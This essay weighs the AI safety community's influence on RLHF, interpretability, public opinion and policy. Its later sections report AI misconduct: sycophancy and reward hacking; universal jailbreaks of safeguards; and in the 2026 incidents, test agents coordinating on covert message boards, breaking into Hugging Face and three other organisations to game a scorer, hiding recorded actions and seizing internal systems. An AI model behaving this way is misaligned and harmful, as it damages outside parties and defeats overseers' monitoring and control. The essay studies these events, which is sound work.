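Companies also had bad experiences with models that misbehaved. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, users taught it to post racist abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. In November 2022 Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, and took it down after three days because it wrote confident nonsense in the style of research papers. Businesses that used chatbots later found they could be liable for what the chatbots told people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to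 compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds. These incidents gave the companies reason to want better-behaved models even if they were not worried about human extinction.

However, Microsoft had known since Tay that a badly behaved chatbot was a liability, and Meta still had the problem more than six years later. The commercial motive was not enough to produce a solution quickly, partly because the early models were too weak to be worth fixing. Tay would not have been very useful even if it had been polite.

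### The argument about who else would have built it

In the January 2023 post, Christiano wrote that people would have done RLHF sooner or later. His team worked on it before it mattered much commercially, and he thought others would have started once it did. As evidence he pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Christiano expected that if nobody adopted RLHF, it would be because cruder methods worked just as well.

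His main critic in the comments, apparently Oliver Habryka, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which was also the argument behind his estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment. He pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline between the two releases. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He acknowledged Anthropic as an exception but didn't think it counted because many of the same people worked there. An RLHF team that had developed independently of Christiano's circle would persuade him.

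The critic also rejected Schulman as an example, because Schulman cared about safety himself. He guessed that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had made a forceful case to him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

There is evidence for both views of Schulman. He co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. But he was also lead author of the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, so the method drew on his speciality. He is therefore a poor example of what an outsider would have done. Still, caring about safety didn't stop Christiano or most of his colleagues from working on RLHF, so it is hard to see why it would have stopped Schulman.

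### What rival labs did

Meta comes closest to the outsider the critic asked for. In August 2022 it launched a public chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which it planned to improve with user feedback. A companion paper, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), compared several ways of using this feedback, including rewards. A method called DIRECTOR, which trains the language model to predict which words people will find acceptable, beat the reward-based approach when people gave only a thumbs up or down. Feedback on a model with 3 billion parameters also helped improve one with 175 billion.

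The critic was right that Meta had no RLHF pipeline like OpenAI's, but Meta had tried something similar and preferred an alternative. Google had also used human ratings by then. In January 2022 it described its chatbot LaMDA, which discarded replies that raters would probably have found unsafe and ranked the rest. DeepMind had used RLHF in two chatbots it described in 2022, but the critic would not have counted them because Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, worked on both.

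The critic thought that "Sydney" settled the matter. This was the internal name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which told a reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Relying on an outside researcher's guess that Microsoft had used the next best method to RLHF, the critic called the product "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply done a bad job, because Sydney often repeated itself, while LaMDA and OpenAI's earlier models did not, even though they hadn't gone through RLHF.

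Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case can't settle much. "Unviable" was also too strong, because Microsoft kept the service running, at first by limiting conversations to five exchanges. Sydney is better evidence of how much a company wanted a controllable chatbot, since Microsoft had to restrict its main new product ten days after launch.

Comparisons within OpenAI are more informative because the company controlled the training. Christiano cited tests of two OpenAI models, one that imitated highly rated answers and another that went through RLHF, and called the difference real but modest. The critic's side can cite Ouyang and colleagues, who found that people preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on imitation about 73% of the time. Two models trained on collections of public language tasks, the main alternative at the time, won less than 30%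 of their comparisons with the same baseline. InstructGPT's lead is substantial, but it may not have decided whether a product succeeded, especially as some commenters thought people loved ChatGPT mostly because it was free and easy to use.

Another commenter suggested that RLHF was only slightly better at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, which would explain why average scores understate its value to companies. A firm can tolerate mediocre answers, but Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because it was posting offensive messages.

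Within months of ChatGPT's release, companies with no ties to the safety community adopted RLHF. Baidu listed it among the methods behind its Ernie Bot in March 2023, and Meta used more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, released that July. Their adoption shows that there was commercial demand for RLHF. It is weaker evidence about whether Baidu or Meta would have invented the method, because OpenAI had already published it and shown that products trained with it would sell.

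Simpler substitutes for RLHF also appeared quickly. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning, and people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The same month, a Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta later used it for Llama 3. The Stanford method started from the mathematics of RLHF, so it might have come later without the earlier work, but developing it did not require a safety motive.

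Without the safety community, companies would most likely have sold chatbots trained on human ratings a year or two later than they did, perhaps using training methods closer to Meta's or Google's. That is only a guess, but Meta's 2022 experiments and the 2019 university work make a five-year delay seem unlikely.

### What the head start was worth

If others would soon have built RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues in its defence, the community deserves little of the blame for ChatGPT but also little of the credit for the technique. The critic noticed this problem and said that, in earlier conversations, people who worked on RLHF had defended it partly by saying that nobody else would do it.

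Christiano instead claims credit for timing. He says it was valuable to do RLHF early so that researchers could start on harder problems, and that his critics worry too much about its commercial effects. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than turned out to be necessary. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, because researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

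The early start still trained people. Many of the researchers on these papers learned to run such experiments on large models while RLHF was still obscure, and went on to lead safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the British institute. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and it would be smaller if they would have learned the same skills on another project.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 and used it in Claude, which it released to the public in March 2023. The method replaces many of the human judgements in RLHF with a model's. Anthropic writes a list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle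 better. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and uses it as in RLHF.

Firms would probably have used AI instead of people to judge answers for profit alone, because human comparisons are slow and expensive. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 describes using the model itself to check whether answers followed written rules about what to refuse. The report came out only three months after Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, so OpenAI had probably reached the idea independently, although some of its staff also belonged to the safety community. In September 2023, researchers at Google reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries, and gave the cost of human labels as a reason for trying it.

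The case for crediting the community is stronger for the written principles, especially for their publication. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in May 2023, and OpenAI followed a year later with its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Publishing such a document makes it easier for people to point out when a company fails to follow it, so a company concerned only with its reputation might have kept its rules private. But business customers like to know what a model will refuse to do, and OpenAI may have wanted to answer complaints about political bias. DeepMind had also written a list of rules for one of its chatbots before Anthropic's paper appeared. The community perhaps deserves credit for bringing about this openness a year or two sooner, but not much credit for the training method.

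### Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, took much longer to become useful. Chris Olah and his colleagues began this work at Google in the mid-2010s and continued it at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Academics had already made pictures of what individual parts of image-recognition networks respond to. Google and OpenAI paid for the research for years without a product that needed it.

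Interpretability tools entered safety testing in 2025. That March, Anthropic described an experiment in which it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. In September 2025, Anthropic used similar tools to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. It found internal signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and the model behaved somewhat worse when Anthropic suppressed them.

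Customers did want explanations of models' decisions, as the sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued. A bank that refuses a loan may have to give reasons, and software that estimates which facts about the applicant affected the decision has been available since the 2010s. But this software only changes the model's inputs and measures how the output changes. It met the demand without anyone having to understand the inside of the network, so customer demand does not explain Olah's research.

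The method's practical record also suggests that the commercial incentive to develop it was weak. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for breaking a network's activity into readable pieces, after a much simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests. A company interested only in profit would hardly have funded a decade of research to reach that point. But investors have since become interested. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic.

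The community therefore deserves more credit for interpretability than for RLHF, even though RLHF has changed far more products. Without the community, universities would have continued with smaller interpretability projects, and companies might have started serious work only when models became important enough for their failures to be costly. The community probably brought that work forward by several years. The value of this head start depends on whether auditors come to rely on the tools, and so far only a few companies use them before release.

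### Obedience and safety

Inventing a technique does not automatically earn someone credit for making models safer, because the technique may do something else. RLHF mostly made models do what people asked. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But it was no less biased on standard tests, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

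Companies later trained models to refuse such requests, using the same technique with different instructions for the raters. This made some kinds of misuse harder, but commercial pressure would have led companies to do much of it anyway, since a chatbot that explains how to hurt people is bad for business. Anthropic, by contrast, built its filters against biological misuse largely to meet its own policy.

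RLHF also rewards whatever people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them. In 2017, a simulated robot that OpenAI was training to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding it. In language models, this problem shows up as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. A commercial signal had contributed to the problem, since OpenAI later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check.

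*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a research paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that RLHF has become more prominent for advancing capabilities than for improving safety. It warns that relying on RLHF without other safety techniques risks further commitment to a flawed approach. Christiano largely agrees about the limits. He never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very powerful systems, and thought people would learn more about its failures by building it than by arguing about them. He also rejects the worry that RLHF hides problems that companies would otherwise have to fix properly, because he thinks they would have hidden them with cruder methods instead. If he is right, the community's early work neither kept companies from using a bad technique nor committed them to one.

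## Did the safety community cause public concern about AI?

American opinion of AI soured in 2023 and has hardly improved since. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026.

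Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and its 2023 survey around the start of August. In between, ChatGPT became a household name, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The community's most famous warnings came out in the same eight months in which most people first heard of chatbots, so an annual poll can't separate the effects of the warnings from those of the chatbots.

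### Concern since 2023

Long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out, but two other American series help. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many people think AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2026) reports how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race, a question it first asked Americans in April 2023. The table gives percentages of US adults.

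| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 (November–December) | 37 (March), 43 (June) | 45 (April) |

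Worry about extinction from AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose most of the way back. The safety community was campaigning for SB 1047 in California in 2024, so the dip is hard to explain if its warnings drive public opinion. It is almost as hard to explain if chatbots do, since many more people were using them by then. Perhaps familiarity reassured people for a while.

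Concern has recently risen most among the young. According to Pew Research Center, most of the increase among Americans aged 30 and over came in the first two years of its series, but concern among younger adults has kept rising. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s are more concerned than excited about AI, up 24 points since 2021. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% from 2025 to 2026.

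People looking for a first job can worry about AI without any prompting from philosophers. Older people are worried about work too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The trend is less clear when people are asked about their own industry. In August 2024, 48% of American workers told YouGov that AI would cut jobs in their industry, compared with 31% in June 2025 and 41% in April 2026.

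### Worried about what, and how much?

In a YouGov poll in April 2026, 45% of respondents were concerned about extinction, but only 18% were very concerned. In the same poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs. YouGov showed each respondent ten harms from a list of fifteen, and 37% were very concerned about even the least worrying, the reinforcement of society's biases. A decline in human oversight of decisions, which is close to the safety community's fear of losing control, made 57% very concerned, though many of them may have been thinking of software that rejects loan applications.

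YouGov's extinction question is also hard to interpret. A respondent may be concerned because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if very unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead, 27% thought AI would probably cause extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Wording can also push the figure much higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours strict rules for AI, in which 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's exact sentence. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey. Respondents can easily agree that something should be a global priority, because the question doesn't ask what should give way to it.

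When pollsters ask people to choose the most important issues, few choose AI. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two, while 25% thought AI would probably end humanity but left it off their list. Only about 2% both expected extinction and gave AI priority. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* records answers to an open question about the country's biggest problem. No more than 1% named advances in computers and technology, the nearest category to AI, in any month from April to September 2026. That period includes the weeks after the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside companies. Some people worried about AI may be in other categories, such as unemployment.

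The difference between concern and salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with others) affects the earlier question of why governments acted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that when the public gives an issue low priority, insiders and institutions mostly determine policy. If so, the community's contacts in Whitehall and Washington probably did more for safety institutes than its open letters did by frightening voters.

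### The letters and the book against the record

FLI published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. The following month, YouGov put its extinction question to 20,810 Americans, and 46% said they were concerned. That is still the highest figure in the American series, which is consistent with the letter having frightened people, but YouGov had not asked Americans this question before the letter, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

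The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and newspapers around the world put extinction in their headlines. On 20 November, after the Bletchley summit, YouGov (2023) found concern at 43%, slightly lower than in April. MarketingProfs reports that a YouGov survey at the end of 2024 found 36%. If the statement raised concern, most of the effect had gone by then.

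Both before and after ChatGPT's release, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, only 5% chose robots or AI. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in June 2023, just after the statement and Sunak's public response to it. AI was the only cause that more people chose than in 2022, but it was still far behind nuclear war, which 55% chose.

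This is the best polling evidence that the warnings had some effect, because ChatGPT by itself gives little reason to expect extinction. Someone whose chatbot invents a reference might worry about misinformation or cheating in schools. The idea that AI could end humanity has to come from somewhere else, and in the spring of 2023 it was coming from the safety community and the scientists who had joined it. Still, the fifteen months between the two polls also included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the news that Microsoft's chatbot had told a reporter it loved him. According to the same YouGov article, only 17% of Britons thought first of the apocalypse when they thought about AI.

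In answers to another YouGov question, the share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% by early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and to 64% by June 2023. The safety community's books and talks may have contributed to the first rise, but so may the pandemic, which probably made people keener on contingency plans of every kind.

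In 2025 the community tried again, on a larger scale, to raise public concern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out in September and became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

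The timing suggests that neither campaign caused most of the rise in concern. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about extinction from AI rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, before the book or the statement appeared. Nine months later, after both had appeared, it was 45%. Americans were becoming more pessimistic about AI in general around the same time. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose by five points between March and June.

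A campaign can raise concern without causing a detectable change in polls. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the book and the statement reached a tenth of American adults and made a fifth of those newly concerned. National concern would rise by two points, which is the change YouGov recorded. But each of these polls surveyed about 1,100 people and has a margin of error of about four points, so two polls have to differ by nearly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The polls rule out a large and lasting effect of the 2025 campaigns on answers to this question, but they provide little evidence about a small one.

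### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Experiments can show effects of warnings about AI that national polls would miss, because researchers decide who sees the warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They wanted to test the complaint of many ethics researchers that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

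Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69, enough that some would look significant by chance.

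The same readers did not consistently worry less about present harms. In February they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. The critics' strongest evidence came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed significance after the correction, and the June experiment, with 4,800 people, found no similar drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

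So extinction warnings change what people believe about extinction, at least for a few minutes. Because the study had a control group, it is firmer evidence of an effect than the polls are. It is a weaker answer to the critics at Bletchley, who were complaining mostly about how ministers and journalists spent their time. A front-page story about extinction leaves less room there for one about biased hiring software, even if readers can worry about both.

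Kestin and Soares tried a longer kind of persuasion at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke about his book, discussed it with Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and took questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

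Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Events like this may persuade newcomers, but few newcomers attended this one.

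Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unconnected to their own experience.

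They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot. The team work for campaigning organisations, and one member works for a campaign agency, so they have an interest in concluding that the field needs better campaigns. But they share the community's fear of catastrophe, and would presumably have preferred to find that talking about it works.

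### Films, scientists and companies

Science fiction had been introducing people to the idea of hostile AI for decades. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but in 2016 only one Briton in twenty put robots or AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The films probably do more to explain why people understood the warnings so quickly in 2023 than why they took them seriously. The community's own writing was also in circulation before ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study of academics, most participants traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction, but one pointed to the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark. That interviewee thought the stories made a risk easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

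Hinton told the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He probably convinced many people who would have ignored Yudkowsky, though no poll isolates the effect of his resignation, which came between the letter and the statement. Even if the community had no part in changing his mind, it organised the statement he signed four weeks later, which brought his warning more press coverage.

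Company leaders also issued warnings. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. Two years later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which is close to what young Americans now tell pollsters they fear. If Amodei belongs to the safety community, then the community also helped spread the fear about jobs, a subject it had mostly left to economists and unions. Companies were also citing AI as the reason for layoffs, which persuade people more than interviews do.

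Some public concern about AI is about the large amount of power that data centres use, rather than what AI does. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% said that higher electricity costs were their main concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. People can worry about their electricity bills without having read the safety community's open letters.

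Without the AI safety community, about as many Americans would probably still say they are more concerned than excited about AI, because most of that concern is about jobs, deepfakes, privacy and children's safety. Fewer would worry about extinction, perhaps by several percentage points, with a larger difference in 2023 than today. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments, in which warnings changed beliefs about catastrophe and very little else. If it is right, the community also deserves less of the blame it gets from ethics researchers for distracting from present harms, since the public kept worrying about them.

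### Persuading legislators

Winning over a few hundred legislators matters more to policy than shifting a poll by a few points, and campaigners can talk to legislators one at a time. Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign, thinks most politicians have never heard the argument for extinction risk, and that telling them plainly is usually enough. He thinks most AI policy organisations wrongly act as if politicians had heard it and needed persuading, so they worry about sounding respectable. In the Harvard survey, people who knew little about the subject changed their views most, which is consistent with his account, but there were only 15 of them.

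ControlAI counts 112 British lawmakers as supporters of its campaign. Outsiders can check much of this count because ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, and any politician listed by mistake would have had good reason to complain. *The Guardian* also reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. The count is therefore probably about right, and it is unusual for a small group to win this much support in little more than a year.

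It is harder to know how many of the 112 supporters were already worried about AI before ControlAI wrote to them. Even if all of them sit at Westminster, they make up less than a tenth of the more than 1,400 members of the two Houses of Parliament. A fairer test would compare the voting records or parliamentary questions of members whom ControlAI happened to brief early with those of members it briefed later, but nobody seems to have published one.

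PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, ran a narrower campaign in Britain. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without details of its safety tests. The letter may have been easier to sign because people could agree that companies should keep their promises without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Its demand was also specific enough that people could later check whether Google had met it.

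In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Safety campaigners credit the result partly to hundreds of phone calls that activists made to congressional offices. Groups with ties to the safety community, such as Encode, had also lobbied against the provision.

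Many others with more influence over Republican senators also opposed the ban on state AI laws, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and people in the music business. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it the night before the vote. She said the ban could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She didn't cite catastrophic risk, and she had her state's music industry to protect.

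Most senators turned against the ban only after the compromise collapsed, so its defeat was not as inevitable as the margin makes it look. Simultaneous pressure from many groups, including safety groups, may have mattered in those last hours. Activists' phone calls could have influenced votes, because they reached the right offices in time. Strong evidence that they did would be a senator or staff member saying that the calls had changed a vote.

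The ban's supporters tried again. Congress kept a similar measure out of a defence bill in December 2025, but Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Public opinion was too divided to be a strong obstacle. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 40% of Americans opposed letting the federal government block state AI laws, 31% supported it and 30% were unsure.

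Even a small share of the credit for the Senate vote could matter a lot. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law later in 2025, and the ban on state AI laws would probably have made them unenforceable. The governors and the music business were defending other laws, so they protected the safety community's bills unintentionally.

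## Have the credited measures reduced risk?

For most of the disputed measures, there is little evidence on whether they have reduced risk. The clearest figures are for safeguards against misuse, which the British institute tests by timing how long experts take to break them.

### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours for the second and had to invent a new attack.

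The second model was therefore about 40 times harder to break, and the institute thinks a novice would have taken far longer than its experts. It attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, new safety training at OpenAI and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The institute also contributed by telling companies about the weaknesses it found. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had beaten its filters with a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned the filters instead of just blocking that attack. Both companies have an interest in looking cooperative, but their claims are specific enough for the testers to have contradicted them.

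Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and some recent systems failed against basic, publicly available attacks. Well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to break a model may not remain a good measure of its safety.

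The institute's data also suggest that more capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a public competition to attack AI systems, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The institute thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. This helps the community's case, since someone had to persuade companies to make that effort. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic's own policy led the company to make it for its filters.

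Even a strong safeguard on a closed model protects people only temporarily, because open-weight models catch up, and anyone can download one and cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 the institute estimated that leading open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A filter on a closed model may therefore delay attackers by only about half a year. The value of that delay depends on whether defenders use it, for example to fix vulnerable software.

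### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during the kind of test that frontier safety policies call for. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI ran the models without the full protections it gives its customers. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store.

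Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers. Their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scoring program did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

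Outsiders had given general warnings. METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder. In March the British institute had published a test of whether agents could escape the containers in which developers run them. But no outsider seems to have been watching OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI's own staff had more specific warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the board on 27 June, and that they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, after an outage, the security team rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the board, and the company restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

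OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the break-in, but did not use it on the July tests. The tool monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made both estimates with hindsight, so they may be too favorable. But they suggest that the company had useful safety measures and failed to apply them to its own experiments, and its Preparedness Framework had not made it do so.

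Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside systems only after Fortune (2026) and others had reported break-ins by OpenAI's models. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and by the next day had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. The evidence had gone unread for about three months. A mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the models connected to the internet.

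The British institute also had an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, without the usual safeguards. The model then took unauthorised actions, which the institute says affected real people and organisations.

These incidents count against the community as well as the companies. Tests for dangerous capabilities are among the community's main contributions to policy, and testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Within a few months, three organisations that take safety seriously failed to contain such tests. Companies would probably have measured hacking skill anyway, because they sell security tools and fear lawsuits, but perhaps less thoroughly. The tests did expose the behaviour before the models became more capable.

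After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. They worked unpaid, spent six days in total at its offices and received more than a thousand unedited transcripts. They found that agents had disguised some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Few people outside the safety community could have done this work at such short notice. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, which left out most of the early warnings and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any important cuts.

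### Why did the companies slow down?

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

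The second reason is the best evidence from 2026 that a safety policy changed what a company did. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face and outsiders had not seen the model, so OpenAI would have had little reason to announce a second problem if it had wanted only to end the scandal.

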